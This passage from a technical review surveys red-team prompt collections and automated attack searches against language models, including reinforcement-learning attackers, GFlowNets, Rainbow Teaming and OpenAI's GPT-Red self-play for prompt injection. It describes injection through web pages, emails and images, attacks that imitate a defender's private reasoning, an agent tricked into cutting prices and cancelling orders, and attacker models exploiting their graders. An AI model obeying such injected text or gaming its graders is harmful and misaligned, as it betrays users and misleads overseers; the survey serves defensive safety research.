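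Overall, 18.3% of attacks succeeded when the instructions named only the broad area, 16.1% when they named the narrower area, and 17.3% when they named a specific harm. More detail lowered the success rate for physical harm from 14.6% to 12.5%, but for psychological harm the rate fell from 20.7% to 16.0% at the middle level, then rose to 22.7% for a specific harm. In the statistical model, changing the type of harm shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, close to the 1.31 for changing the model under attack.

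Instructions that included examples succeeded more often (21.7% against 14.4%), while those that defined the harm succeeded less often (15.1% against 18.7%). These differences are weaker evidence because only two of the five original instructions had examples and only two had definitions. Other features of those instructions could explain the differences.

The experiment had no human participants, and the researchers chose the harms, so it can't show which harms attackers would seek on their own. It does show how keeping only successful prompts can unbalance a collection. If a developer requested equal numbers of prompts about specific physical and psychological harms, then at the rates above, nearly twice as many of the prompts kept would be about psychological harm. The imbalance would probably be smaller for a developer who starts from a helpful-only model.

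People reuse published collections of red-team prompts. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who work with such collections. Twelve had built their own, and ten used existing ones unchanged. Anyone who uses a collection unchanged also takes on its creators' categories and assumptions. All 22 had a background in computer science, and 19 worked only on single-turn prompts. Only three came from industry, so the interviews provide little evidence about what the large developers do privately.

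### Imitating examples

Having people write prompts is slow and expensive, so most large collections now rely on models to generate them. Bai and colleagues generated 140,335 prompts by few-shot expansion, in which a developer shows a model a few sample prompts and has it write more of the same kind. The developer repeats this with different samples until the collection is large enough.

The new prompts tend to have the same gaps as the old ones because the model generates them from random samples of the old ones. Suppose 1% of the original prompts use a certain tactic, and each request to the model includes five samples. About 95% of requests (0.99⁵) will then contain no example of the tactic. If the model reproduces the mix faithfully, about 1,400 of 140,000 new prompts will use the tactic, which is still 1%. If it overproduces the most common patterns, that share will shrink. Adding the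 output to the pool and sampling again can shrink it further.

A language model does sometimes produce tactics that are missing from the sample prompts it is given, because it was trained on far more text than those samples. But it generates new prompts by continuing the samples, and nothing in the procedure rewards it for departing from them.

Plainly asking a model for prompts, without giving it samples, also leaves gaps. Radharapu, Robinson and colleagues (2023), in *AART*, adapted an earlier automated method to write prompts about dangerous activities for a product with users around the world. The model varied the activity but apparently not the setting, since none of the 3,899 prompts contained any of the place names they searched for.

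### Filling in a grid

*AART*, a paper from Google, instead proposes planning the variety in advance. A developer picks the dimensions that matter for a product, and a language model lists values for each. In the demonstration, the dimensions were harmful activities, types of text (such as a social media post or a textbook chapter) and places. The developer can edit the lists and decide how many prompts each value should get. The model then writes prompts for particular combinations of values, and each prompt has a label recording what it was meant to include.

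Building prompts from a grid of listed values solves the main problem with imitation, because a value on the list gets prompts even if it rarely appears in anyone's samples. The researchers counted keywords in 3,269 grid prompts and in Anthropic's crowdworker attacks. Keywords for places appeared 41 times per 100 prompts in the grid set and 1.6 times per 100 in the crowdworkers' attacks. For harmful activities, the rates were 38 and 3.2 per 100. The comparison favours the grid, since the keywords came from the dimensions used to build it and the crowdworkers had a different task.

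Even so, the result was uneven. Mexico, Europe, Africa, Asia and Micronesia accounted for 53% of the place names found. How-to guides made up 5% of the prompts, while 13 other types of text appeared once each. The developers could have corrected this by editing the lists, but they skipped that step for the demonstration. Rebalancing could not have added categories that were missing from the lists. A grid of activities, text types and places produces requests from users who want something harmful, but not cases in which an agent does damage during an innocent task.

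Newer generators often have the model write as an invented person, or persona. *AutoRed* (2025), for instance, describes its collection by the personas' industry, skill level and attitude. Personas vary who is asking and how they talk, so they can add situations that a list of topics would miss, but they are all still people asking for something.

### Varied words, narrow coverage

A large vocabulary can make a collection of prompts look broader than it is. In *TRIDENT* (ACL 2025), Wu, Mao and colleagues argue that dataset builders have concentrated on varied wording and neglected variety in harmful aims and tactics. They compared their own persona-generated collection with six others: the 2022 crowdworker attacks; the grid prompts from *AART*; AttaQ, which combines several sources; SafeRLHF, which a model generated from samples; WildJailbreak, which recombines tactics found in existing data;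 and the harmful requests in WildChat, a set of real conversations with ChatGPT.

The table below gives four of their measures. Self-BLEU measures how much the prompts share short runs of words, so a lower score means more varied wording. To measure how varied the prompts' aims were, the researchers had a model sort the prompts into 100 categories and reported the entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is each category's share. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of categories, which ranges from 1 if every prompt falls into the same category to 100 if all categories are equally common.

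| Collection | Self-BLEU | Effective number of aims (of 100) | Largest of seven broad categories | Prompts using role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworker attacks | 0.04 | 46 | Violence, 55% | 2% |
| Grid prompts | 0.13 | 37 | Violence, 86% | 6% |
| AttaQ | 0.08 | 34 | Violence, 78% | 4% |
| SafeRLHF | 0.06 | 38 | Violence, 67% | 1% |
| WildJailbreak | 0.05 | 45 | Discrimination, 32% | 23% |
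| WildChat | 0.04 | 47 | Sexual content, 55% | 17% |
| Trident (persona-generated) | 0.04 | 74 | Violence, 28% | 11% in the version with added tactics |

The crowdworker attacks show that measuring only the variety of wording can miss differences in aims and tactics. Their wording is as varied as Trident's by this measure, but they have an effective number of 46 aims, compared with Trident's 74. The contrast in tactics is sharper, with role-play appearing in 2% of the crowdworker attacks and 17% of the WildChat requests, although these two collections have the same Self-BLEU score.

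Among the six older collections, those with more varied wording generally cover more aims, so vocabulary is a rough guide to topics even if it reveals little about tactics. Wu and colleagues were also promoting their own dataset, Trident. They generated it from 14 categories of harm and organised the 100 aims under the same 14, which gives it an advantage on that measure. Trident was still the most evenly balanced of the seven collections when they checked them against two other lists of categories. The grid prompts look worse than they should because their makers set out to cover only dangerous and illegal activities.

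### When most prompts fall into one category

An unbalanced collection of prompts can still have good coverage. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) reports the mix of about 9,000 safety-related prompts that OpenAI sampled from real ChatGPT traffic for testing, not training. Illicit activity made up 67.1%, hate 13.7%, sensitive information 9.8% and erotic content 9.4%. Coverage, as used here, weights situations by how often they arise, so if two-thirds of the risky requests in actual use concern illicit activity, a collection with the same mix has good coverage.

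The imbalance still gives a developer who watches only the overall score little reason to work on the smaller categories. If a model's safety score on erotic content improved by ten percentage points, its overall score would rise by only 0.9 points, while the same improvement on illicit activity would add 6.7. The illicit category ranges from shoplifting to biological weapons, so its large share of the prompts doesn't guarantee many on the most dangerous subjects. Yuan and colleagues used a separate set of 620 prompts to test for biological risks.

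A collection of prompts that matches one group's use can also be badly out of proportion for another group. Erotic content made up 9.4% of OpenAI's sample, while sexual content made up 55% of the harmful requests in WildChat, which also came from people using ChatGPT. Both figures could be right, because the two studies defined and filtered their categories differently, and WildChat's users had agreed to share their conversations.

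### Measuring coverage

The most common method is to sort prompts into categories and count them. The counts are easy to understand and show developers where to add prompts, but they depend heavily on the list of categories. Human reviewers found that discrimination and hate speech were the leading topics in the crowdworker attacks. When Wu and colleagues had a model sort the same collection into seven categories, violence was the largest, with 55% of the prompts. Their list had no category for theft, fraud or drugs, so the model had to put prompts about those subjects in other categories. This may also explain why 86% of the grid prompts, which include insurance fraud and tax evasion, were classified as violence.

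Category counts also miss any kind of prompt that has no category. Ganguli and colleagues found that reviewers often chose the tag "Other", and concluded that a fixed set of tags was unlikely to be complete. Separate counts for dimensions like topic and language also hide missing combinations, such as Korean prompts about fraud.

Keyword searches take little effort but miss many references. When Radharapu and colleagues read 120 of their grid prompts, they found that 97% referred to the intended place, far above the keyword rate. A prompt meant for southern Europe, for example, might mention only Rome.

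Growth figures can also mislead because they don't show how many examples a category has. In *StepSafe* (2026), red-teaming added 512 unsafe examples to a set of training data for agents. Among the unsafe examples, the share of reporting faults rose 7.9-fold and that of failures in responding to incidents rose 3.2-fold, but both categories had been rare. Two others, environmental harm and faulty governing rules, still had almost no examples.

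Embedding distance can measure how varied a collection of prompts is without a list. A model converts each prompt into a long series of numbers, called an embedding, so that prompts with similar meanings get similar numbers. A larger average distance between pairs of prompts suggests a more varied collection, but a high average can also come from a few groups that are far apart. For example, if 100 prompts sit on a line ten units long, half at each end, the average distance between two prompts is about 5, even though there are only two kinds of prompt. If the prompts are evenly spaced along the line, the average is about 3.4.

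Embeddings also separate prompts well by subject, so a blunt question and a jailbreak on the same subject can be close together. But a prompt in code may be far from its plain equivalent just because it looks strange.

Counting clusters, or groups of nearby embeddings, avoids the problem with averages, since the collection with prompts only at the two ends would count as two clusters. But the number depends on how finely the software divides the data, and a cluster of three prompts counts as much as one of 3,000. Some kinds of harm also don't form clusters. On Wu and colleagues' map of their prompts, the narrower categories formed distinct groups, while violent and non-violent crimes were scattered across the whole map.

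None of these measures compares the collection with actual use. A developer can make that comparison by applying the same categories or embeddings to a sample of real conversations and looking for regions with many conversations but few seed prompts. This works for common situations but not for a new product or an attack that nobody has tried yet.

### From a gap to a failure

A survey can establish that a collection has no prompts of some kind, but not that a model trained on the collection will fail on such prompts. The model may already handle them, or training on similar prompts may correct its responses to them. For example, Bai and colleagues' human-written prompts lack role-play attacks, so their model probably got little practice with that tactic, but this doesn't establish how the finished model would have responded to it.

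Wu and colleagues also fine-tuned the small model Llama 3.1-8B on different subsets of their data, using harmful prompts paired with safe answers written by GPT-4o-mini. They did not use critique or revision. They trained one version only on prompts about violent and non-violent crime, and another on prompts from all 14 categories. The crime-only version was somewhat safer than the other on the two crime categories and less safe on the rest. It was still safer on the rest than the model before fine-tuning, so the training partly generalized to categories it had not covered.

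They ran a similar comparison with tactics, counting an attack as successful only if the response received the highest score for harm. Training on requests reworded in the past tense cut the success rate of past-tense attacks from 41% to 12%. It did not reduce the success rate of attacks that used personas, which went from 44% to 49%. On a set of jailbreaks collected from the internet, the rate fell from 49% to 30%. Training on a mixture of six tactics lowered the rates further on all three, to 3%, 9% and 20%.

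The mixture had the advantage of harder prompts as well as more varied ones. When adding tactics to it, the researchers kept a reworded prompt only if it got past the safety training of Llama 3.1-8B, the same model family they later trained. The experiment therefore can't separate the effects of difficulty and variety.

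## Prompts found by search against a model

Wu and colleagues ran a very simple search by keeping only the prompts that got past a model's safety training. In a fuller search, like Google's for Gemini, a judge also scores the target's answers, and an attacker model uses those scores to decide what to try next. The judge is usually another model trained to recognise harmful text.

Searching for prompts that make a model fail should suit critique-and-revise training, because every successful prompt comes with a bad answer to correct. But a search can find the same failure thousands of times, and whether it does depends largely on which prompts the developer rewards and keeps. The searches described here supplied prompts for testing, fine-tuning on refusals or reinforcement learning, but none supplied them for critique and revision.

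### Rewarding success alone

Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, attacked a chatbot that DeepMind had built on its large model Gopher. They first had Gopher write half a million questions without showing it any examples. About 3.7% of the questions drew an offensive reply. They fine-tuned the question writer on those successes and then trained it further with reinforcement learning, to maximise

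E[R(y)] − β × KL(π, π₀)

Here π is the attacker, y is the target's answer to one of the attacker's prompts, and R(y) is the judge's score. E is the average over many prompts and answers. The last term is the usual penalty, with strength β, for moving away from the starting model, π₀. The attacker is trained to draw out the most harmful answers it can while still writing roughly as π₀ does.

With the weakest penalty tested, more than 40% of the questions drew an offensive reply. However, 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", a case of mode collapse in which the attacker kept asking what someone would do if they were invisible because such questions often drew offensive replies.

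The objective encourages the attacker to keep writing one kind of prompt. Suppose one kind scores 0.95 on average and a completely different kind scores 0.90. Without the penalty, the attacker gets the best average by writing only the first kind, even though a developer would want to know about both. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, add that the attacker gets no extra reward for trying something new, so it keeps producing whatever worked early in training.

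A stronger penalty increases variety, but it also keeps the attacker close to a starting model that may be bad at attacking. Hong and colleagues tried several strengths and found none that made the prompts both effective and varied. Making the attacker's choice of words more random also increased variety, but not enough. A stronger penalty worked better for Perez and colleagues, whose attacker wrote questions that were about as varied and difficult as those written by paid human attackers.

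Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming*, found a more extreme collapse in prompt diversity. They used basic reinforcement learning to train an attacker against Gemma 2B, a small Google model. The attacker's prompts were almost identical and succeeded 98% of the time. They also worked 91% of the time on one other model, from Mistral, but never on the remaining nine. A developer who put a thousand of these prompts into a critique-and-revise pipeline would get nearly a thousand harmful answers from Gemma, but the model would only practise correcting its answers to one kind of prompt.

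### Adding a reward for novelty

Hong and colleagues changed the objective so that the attacker also earned a reward for prompts unlike its earlier ones. They maximised

E[R(y) − λ₀ log π(x) + λ₁N₁(x) + λ₂N₂(x)] − β × KL(π, π₀)

The term with log π(x) rewards randomness because it is larger for prompts x the attacker was unlikely to write. N₁ is higher when a prompt shares fewer short runs of words with earlier prompts, and N₂ is higher when its embedding is less similar to theirs. The λs weight the terms. Both novelty rewards depend on everything the attacker has already written, so repeating a successful prompt gradually earns less reward.

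In tests, this method produced more varied prompts than reinforcement learning alone. It also drew toxic answers more often from chatbots trained to follow instructions, probably because the attacker explored more widely.

They then attacked Llama 2 7B, a safety-trained Meta model that had given no toxic answers in the company's own test, and found 196 prompts that the judge counted as successes. Some of these successes are doubtful. In one of the four examples in the main paper, Llama says that the questioner is a language model and so can't become a doctor. The judge gave this answer a 94% chance of being toxic. In another, Llama denies that college football is a real activity, which the judge scored at 51%. These answers are confused, but a developer looking for toxic language would learn little from them. When Lee and colleagues tried a similar novelty method on the same model with a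 different judge, they found no successful prompts.

*DiveR-CT* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) identified another weakness in Hong and colleagues' N₂, which compares a new prompt with the whole history. After 10,000 prompts, one more changes the average similarity very little, so an attacker that finds an unusual kind of prompt can keep returning to it. DiveR-CT instead compares each prompt only with its 16 nearest neighbours. Once the attacker has written the same prompt 16 times, a further copy has no novelty because all of its nearest neighbours are identical to it.

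DiveR-CT also stops rewarding the attacker for drawing the most harmful answer possible. It maximises

E[V(x)], subject to E[R(y)] ≥ d

V combines the novelty rewards with the bonus for randomness and the penalty for moving away from the starting model. The average harm score only has to reach a threshold, d. Zhao and colleagues argue that an answer scoring 0.96 is hardly more useful to a red team than one scoring 0.83, particularly as the judge makes mistakes. During training, the method puts more weight on harm when the average is below d and less when it is above. A second constraint keeps the prompts readable.

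They compared the methods on a small chatbot based on GPT-2. In the table below, higher numbers mean more variety.

| Search method | Attack success rate | Variety of wording | Variety of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning alone | 89% | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Curiosity-driven search | 87% | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| DiveR-CT, threshold 0.9 | 87% | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| DiveR-CT, threshold 0.7 | 69% | 0.83 | 0.39 |
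| DiveR-CT, threshold 0.5 | 49% | 0.84 | 0.40 |

Most of the gain in variety of meaning comes from adding any reward for novelty. DiveR-CT's further gain is small in the last column, but that column shows the average distance between prompts, which a few widely separated groups can inflate. On the Vendi score, which is closer to a count of distinct meanings, DiveR-CT scored 0.110 at the highest threshold, compared with 0.076 for curiosity-driven search and 0.010 for reinforcement learning alone. Developers can also control the success rate fairly directly by setting the threshold.

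### Keeping the best prompt in each category

Instead of rewarding an attacker for being different, a developer can reserve a place for each kind of prompt. Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, in *Rainbow Teaming*, used a grid of ten topics and ten styles of attack. For each of the 100 cells z, the search tries to find

x*(z) = the prompt x in cell z with the highest f(x)

where f measures how effective a prompt is. A prompt competes only with others in the same cell, so a very successful fraud prompt can't displace a weaker one about self-harm.

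In each round, the program picks a stored prompt and a different cell. A language model rewrites the prompt to fit that cell's topic and then its style. The target model answers the new prompt, and a judge compares that answer with the answer to the cell's current prompt. The program keeps whichever prompt produced the more harmful answer. The judge compares two answers instead of scoring each one because an attacker can push a fixed score to its maximum, after which the scores no longer show which prompts are better.

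After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the stored prompts succeeded against small safety-trained versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3. Reusing earlier prompts helped because a tactic that works for one crime often needs only small changes to work for another.

The same reuse can fill the grid with near-copies. To prevent this, a filter rejected any rewrite that was too similar to its original, removing about 24% of the rewrites. Without the filter, 99% of the stored prompts succeeded, but their Self-BLEU score rose from 0.42 to 0.79, meaning they shared far more of their wording.

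Samvelyan and colleagues also fine-tuned the Llama 2 model on 1,200 prompts from 12 completed grids, pairing each prompt with a safe refusal written by a larger model. The success rate of 300 prompts from three other grids fell from 92% to 0.3%. But when they ran the search again on the fine-tuned model, 39% of the new prompts succeeded. The topics and styles were the same as before, so the training had left many failures inside categories it covered, and the prompts from the earlier searches revealed almost none of them.

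Like the grids in *AART*, this one has no place for a kind of attack that nobody has listed.

A search can also draw on a much larger fixed stock. Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, started with about 50,000 harmful requests and 13,000 tactics that other researchers had collected. Combining each request with every possible pair of tactics gives more than eight trillion combinations. A small neural network learned which combinations were likely to work and passed them to an attacker model.

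In 10,000 attempts against Llama 3 70B, random combinations of requests and tactics succeeded 8.8% of the time. The search succeeded 15.5% of the time when set to explore widely and 45% when set to favour what had already worked. At the 45% rate, a developer could have 4,500 harmful answers to correct instead of about 900. The search still uses only requests and tactics already in the stock, so it mainly helps developers find the combinations that defeat a particular model.

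### Sampling in proportion to reward

A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, learns to produce many good solutions instead of the single best one. Chemists use GFlowNets to propose varied candidate molecules. Lee and colleagues first applied them to red-teaming, training the attacker to write each prompt with probability

π(x) = R(x) / Z

Here R(x) is a prompt's total reward, and Z is the sum of the rewards of all possible prompts. A prompt with twice the reward of another should appear twice as often. If only two prompts had nonzero rewards, 0.95 and 0.90, the attacker would write the first 51% of the time and the second 49%. With reinforcement learning without a penalty, it would end up writing only the first.

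Training reduces the squared error

(log Z + log π(x) − log R(x))²

which is zero when the attacker writes the prompt exactly as often as it should. No one can add up the rewards of every possible prompt, so the program learns an estimate of Z as it goes.

Harmless prompts vastly outnumber successful attacks, so even tiny rewards for them could take up most of the attacker's output. Lee and colleagues therefore used a reward of roughly

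R(x) = s(x)ᵃ × p₀(x)ᵇ

where s is the judge's probability that the answer is harmful, and p₀ is the probability that an ordinary language model would write the prompt, which discourages gibberish. The exponents a and b control how sharply the reward favours high values. If a is 1, a prompt with s = 0.95 gets about twice the weight of one with s = 0.5. If a is 10, it gets about 600 times the weight.

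These settings were hard to balance against safety-trained models, where the attacker either wrote varied prompts that rarely worked or repeated a few that did. Lee and colleagues therefore saved the successful prompts from the first stage and trained the original attacker to imitate all of them equally. This second stage took less than 5% of the training time and raised the success rate against Gemma 2B from 12% to 85%. The prompts also worked 23% to 77% of the time on ten models the attacker had not trained against.

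Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-GFlowNet*, traced much of the remaining trouble to errors in the estimate of Z. They removed it by comparing prompts in pairs:

(log[π(x₁)/π(x₂)] − log[R(x₁)/R(x₂)])²

If prompt x₁ has twice the reward of prompt x₂, the attacker should write x₁ twice as often, whatever the total reward of all prompts is. The method also ignores pairs with nearly equal rewards, because a small difference may only be noise from the target or the judge.

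The experiment tested 1,024 prompts from each method on a small Qwen model. It measured variety by grouping successful prompts with similar meanings and counting the groups.

| Search method | Attack success rate | Groups of successful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning alone | 92% | 3 |
| Reinforcement learning with a novelty reward | 37% | 4 |
| Rainbow Teaming | 66% | 33 |
| Earlier GFlowNet | 94% | 18 |
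| Stable-GFlowNet | 93% | 134 |

Reinforcement learning and Stable-GFlowNet had nearly the same success rate, but reinforcement learning averaged more than 300 successful prompts per group and Stable-GFlowNet about seven, so success rate alone is a very limited measure of coverage. When Kwon and colleagues fine-tuned models to refuse each method's attacks, the models trained on Stable-GFlowNet's prompts were also the best at resisting the other methods' attacks.

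The ranking of the methods is less certain. Novelty rewards did badly here and in Lee and colleagues' tests, but well in Hong's and Zhao's. Each group was also testing its own method. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that developers may have to tune the novelty weights for each model. Proportional sampling doesn't guarantee varied prompts either. *Generating Attacks for LLMs with GFlowNets* (2026), which reports high success rates in Turkish and English, lists the similarity of its prompts as a weakness.

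### Self-play in GPT-Red

All these methods keep the target fixed during a search. In July 2026, OpenAI described a system that trains the attacker and target together. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, call it the largest documented safety training run and say it used about as much compute as the reinforcement learning of a recent production model. Earlier projects, including Self-RedTeam, had tried similar self-play on a much smaller scale.

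GPT-Red is an attacker model that started as a copy of GPT-5.5. Its main purpose is prompt injection through web pages, emails and other material that an agent reads. In a more direct form of this attack, it tries to override the developer's instructions with a chat message. OpenAI also trained it, less extensively, to draw out ordinary harmful answers.

Each round of self-play starts with a task, a defender model, a place where the attacker may insert text and a goal, such as getting the defender to leak a password. The attacker drafts an attack, tries it on the defender and uses the result to revise it. When it submits a final attack, the program checks whether a real attacker could have made that change and gives no reward if not. The defender then continues its task with the attack in place. The attacker earns a reward if it achieves its goal, and the defender earns one for resisting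 the attack and completing the original task. Training then updates both models.

In a test with an attacker that did not learn between attempts, revising one attack step by step worked better than making the same number of independent attempts.

As the defender learned to resist one strategy, the attacker's success rate fell until the attacker found another. Early in training, the attacker used simple commands to ignore earlier instructions. Later, it learned to imitate the defender's private reasoning, so the defender treated the inserted text as its own thoughts. When the researchers trained only the attacker, it did better against the defender it trained against but worse against others, and was more likely to end up using only a few strategies.

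Self-play against a single defender often led to mode collapse too, because an attacker that finds one strategy the defender can't resist gains little by trying others. OpenAI therefore trained the attacker against many defenders, including some that were highly resistant to different types of attack. No single strategy worked on all of them, so the attacker learned to probe each one for its weaknesses.

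To check this, the researchers trained an early attacker against nine fixed defenders, then tried the attacks it found against each one on the other eight. Many did not transfer, so the attacker had adapted to each defender. But the test doesn't measure how many kinds of attack it had learned overall, and Wallace and colleagues judged the variety within a single task by reading examples.

### Turning ordinary tasks into attacks

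Self-play needs a large supply of situations, and OpenAI made most of them from tasks it already used to train its models' ordinary abilities. If a task requires a web search, for example, the program can pause the defender when the results arrive, let the attacker edit one, and then have the defender continue with the altered result. The researchers did the same with emails, calendars, code files and the outputs of other software. In some tasks, the attacker had to put its instructions in an image, such as a receipt or an advertisement on a web page.

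This is a big change from the prompt collections of 2022, which had no tools. The developer doesn't have to invent a new scenario for each attack, and when its ordinary training expands to a new kind of work, the safety training can expand to the same formats, at least for harm that starts with an attacker.

GPT-Red also worked outside its training tasks. In scenarios from a 2025 public competition, it succeeded more often against GPT-5.1 than the human competitors had. It then attacked an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office and takes orders over Slack. After practising in a simulation, it got the real agent to cut an expensive item's price to $0.50 and cancel another customer's order. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still find scenarios or whole classes of attack that GPT-Red misses.

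### What it did for GPT-5.6

Starting with GPT-5.2, OpenAI used attacks from earlier versions of GPT-Red in training. For GPT-5.6, it used GPT-Red itself to generate prompt injections for the model's reinforcement learning. Wallace and colleagues then tested the finished model in several ways.

| Test of GPT-5.6 | What OpenAI kept out of training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Saved attacks and separate tasks | The stronger half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks, one dataset from each area, and all agentic coding | The model resisted between just over 50% and 89% |
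| New attacks by GPT-Red | The competition scenarios | Fewer than 4% of attacks succeeded |
| Attacks by people | The competition's human-written attacks | The model resisted all of them |

The first row suggests that the training generalised, since the model improved on agentic coding without training on attacks in that area. It also shows that many attacks still worked. Scoring errors account for some of the remaining failures, but Wallace and colleagues do not say how many.

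The result below 4% comes from testing GPT-5.6 in new scenarios, but against GPT-Red, whose attacks it had trained on. An attacker that uses different methods might do better. But the test left out the extra protections in OpenAI's products, which would stop some attacks that fool the model.

The perfect score is also less reassuring than it sounds because people wrote those attacks in 2025 for earlier models, and nobody revised them to try to beat GPT-5.6. Samvelyan and colleagues' experience with Llama 2 shows that a model can resist saved attacks much better than it resists a new search.

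GPT-5.6 also differed from earlier models in ways unrelated to GPT-Red, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of these prompts. But the improvement on attacks that imitate the model's reasoning is too large and specific to ignore. Resistance to them rose from 5.2% for GPT-5.1 to 95.9% for GPT-5.6.

A smaller experiment gives better evidence that the source of the prompts matters. The researchers trained a smaller GPT-5 model against three kinds of attacker. Two never learned, though one of these could practise on the defender, and the third was trained through self-play. The defender's resistance to held-out direct injections improved fastest and finished highest when it trained against the self-play attacker. The defender trained by reinforcement learning each time, so the difference came from the attacks. This supports searching for seed prompts in critique-and-revise training too,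 although nobody has run the same comparison there.

### Goals and starting points

A search still starts from choices people make. In many studies, the attacker's goal is just to elicit an answer that the judge flags. Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, point out that most judges were trained on examples of offensive or criminal content, with few cases of agents leaking data or writing malware. Even when a judge recognises many kinds of harm, an attacker may elicit only the easiest kind, such as profanity.

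Another approach gives the attacker explicit goals. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) pairs each goal with its own scoring criteria before the search begins. Padmakumar and colleagues describe a goal in plain language and have a large model write examples, ways of disguising the request and a scoring guide. Their small attacker also improved on goals it had not trained on. Adding a goal takes little work with this method, but someone still has to think of the goal.

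The search also depends on its starting prompts. Kwon and colleagues first fine-tuned their attacker on two published collections of harmful requests. Zhao and colleagues object that GFlowNets do little to encourage a search for entirely new kinds of attack, and so need a collection like these to start from. Their own method can start without one, but it got its best results on a weak chatbot, where successful prompts are easier to find.

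GPT-Red has a far broader starting point, but its training still favours some areas. Wallace and colleagues say it has practised less on images, multi-turn conversations and ordinary requests for harmful content. In all its prompt-injection tasks, someone is also trying to misuse the defender. If an agent carelessly deleted a user's files during an honest task, the attacker would earn no reward unless deleting them had been the attacker's goal.

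### What the judge can't recognise

Whatever the goal, the attacker learns from the judge's score, not the harm itself. Suppose two types of attack always draw equally harmful answers, but the judge scores answers to the first at 0.9 and answers to the second at 0.05. Reinforcement learning will favour the first. A GFlowNet with exponent a = 1 will write the first 18 times as often, if the prompts are otherwise equally likely, and larger exponents will make the second much rarer. If the judge gives the second type zero, the attacker gets no reward for producing it.

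When Zhao and colleagues replaced their judge with a newer one that recognised more types of harm, DiveR-CT found cybersecurity attacks that it had not produced before. The other methods did not, even with the new judge, so a judge that recognises a type of failure is necessary for finding it but may not be enough.

The opposite mistake is rewarding attacks that didn't work. Kwon and colleagues' judge gave gibberish a modest harm score. Without a check on readability, their GFlowNet learned to write gibberish and found no successful attacks. In *Rainbow Teaming*, an automatic judge counted every cybersecurity attack as a success, while human experts counted only 80% to 94% as successes, depending on the target.

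GPT-Red's attackers also learned to exploit their graders. In one case, a developer had told the defender not to use Unicode symbols, and the attacker asked for a reply in Chinese. The grading program counted the Chinese characters as forbidden symbols. Zhao and colleagues found more general evidence of the problem by rescoring their prompts with a second judge not used in training. The success rate dropped most for the attacker trained by reinforcement learning alone, which had partly learned to exploit the first judge.

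In critique-and-revise training, a false success would give the critic a harmless answer with nothing to correct. If the critic made the same mistake as the judge, it would rewrite the answer anyway, which might teach the model to refuse harmless requests. A missed failure is harder to notice because its prompt is never collected. If the same model serves as judge and critic, the failure may go uncorrected even if someone adds the prompt by hand, because the critic will probably miss it too.

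## Experiments that train on one collection and attack with another

Researchers can measure how much the choice of prompts matters by training copies of one model on different collections and then attacking every copy with every collection. If training against some attacks also protects well against others, all the copies should end up about equally safe. If that protection carries over only a little, each copy will resist attacks like those it trained on and fail on the rest. Most experiments of this kind pair the prompts with ready-made refusals or use reinforcement learning, and only a few involve critiques.

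### Every copy against every attack

In the most direct comparison, Kwon and colleagues trained four copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model. Each copy learned to refuse attacks from a different method: an earlier GFlowNet, Rainbow Teaming, their own Stable-GFlowNet or Jailbreak-R1. Jailbreak-R1 is a larger attacker model that reasons before it writes, and they used it as released. All four copies also trained on the same two public safety datasets. The table gives the attack success rate for 1,024 prompts from each method, averaged over three trials.

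| Source of the attacks | Original model | Copy trained on earlier GFlowNet | Copy trained on Jailbreak-R1 | Copy trained on Rainbow Teaming | Copy trained on Stable-GFlowNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning alone | 91.70% | 0.03% | 0% | 0.03% | 0% |
| Earlier GFlowNet | 93.75% | 4.69% | 19.86% | 64.13% | 0.03% |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 7.36% | 2.96% | 0.26% | 4.82% | 0.55% |
| Rainbow Teaming | 66.11% | 0.33% | 0.46% | 1.76% | 0.23% |
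| Stable-GFlowNet | 92.55% | 22.53% | 56.25% | 83.24% | 0.75% |

The Rainbow-trained copy failed on only 1.76% of Rainbow attacks but on 83.24% of Stable-GFlowNet's, so the training had corrected only about a tenth of the failures on Stable-GFlowNet's attacks. A developer who tested only on Rainbow attacks would think the model was almost fixed. The copy trained on Stable-GFlowNet's attacks failed on 0.75% of Stable-GFlowNet's attacks and 0.23% of Rainbow's. It even resisted the earlier GFlowNet better than the copy trained against that method.

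The successful prompts from reinforcement learning alone fell into about three groups of similar meaning. They almost never worked on any of the copies, even though no copy had trained on them, probably because a model that refuses those few kinds of request refuses nearly all the prompts. Stable-GFlowNet's attacks were far more varied, and those that succeeded against the Rainbow-trained copy still formed 110 groups, compared with 134 for the original model.

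The number of groups in the training prompts doesn't fully explain how much protection they give, though. The earlier GFlowNet found only about 18 groups, compared with 33 for Rainbow Teaming and 75 for Jailbreak-R1, but training on its attacks protected better against Stable-GFlowNet than training on either of the other two sets. The two GFlowNets started from the same attacker model and learned from the same judge, so their attacks probably resemble each other. Resemblance to the test attacks may matter as much as variety. Resemblance also gives Stable-GFlowNet an advantage in this comparison, because the hardest attacks in the table are its own.

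The main results put Rainbow Teaming's success rate on the original model at 66.11%, but an appendix counts only 38 successes in 1,024 prompts, or 3.7%, so the Rainbow figures are uncertain. If the lower figure is right, the original model already refused most Rainbow prompts, and training on them had little to correct. Kwon and colleagues duplicated successful attacks from methods that had few of them until each training set had roughly 900 examples. Jailbreak-R1's 75 or so successes would have appeared about 12 times each, so the copies of the model trained on similar numbers of examples but very different numbers of distinct prompts.

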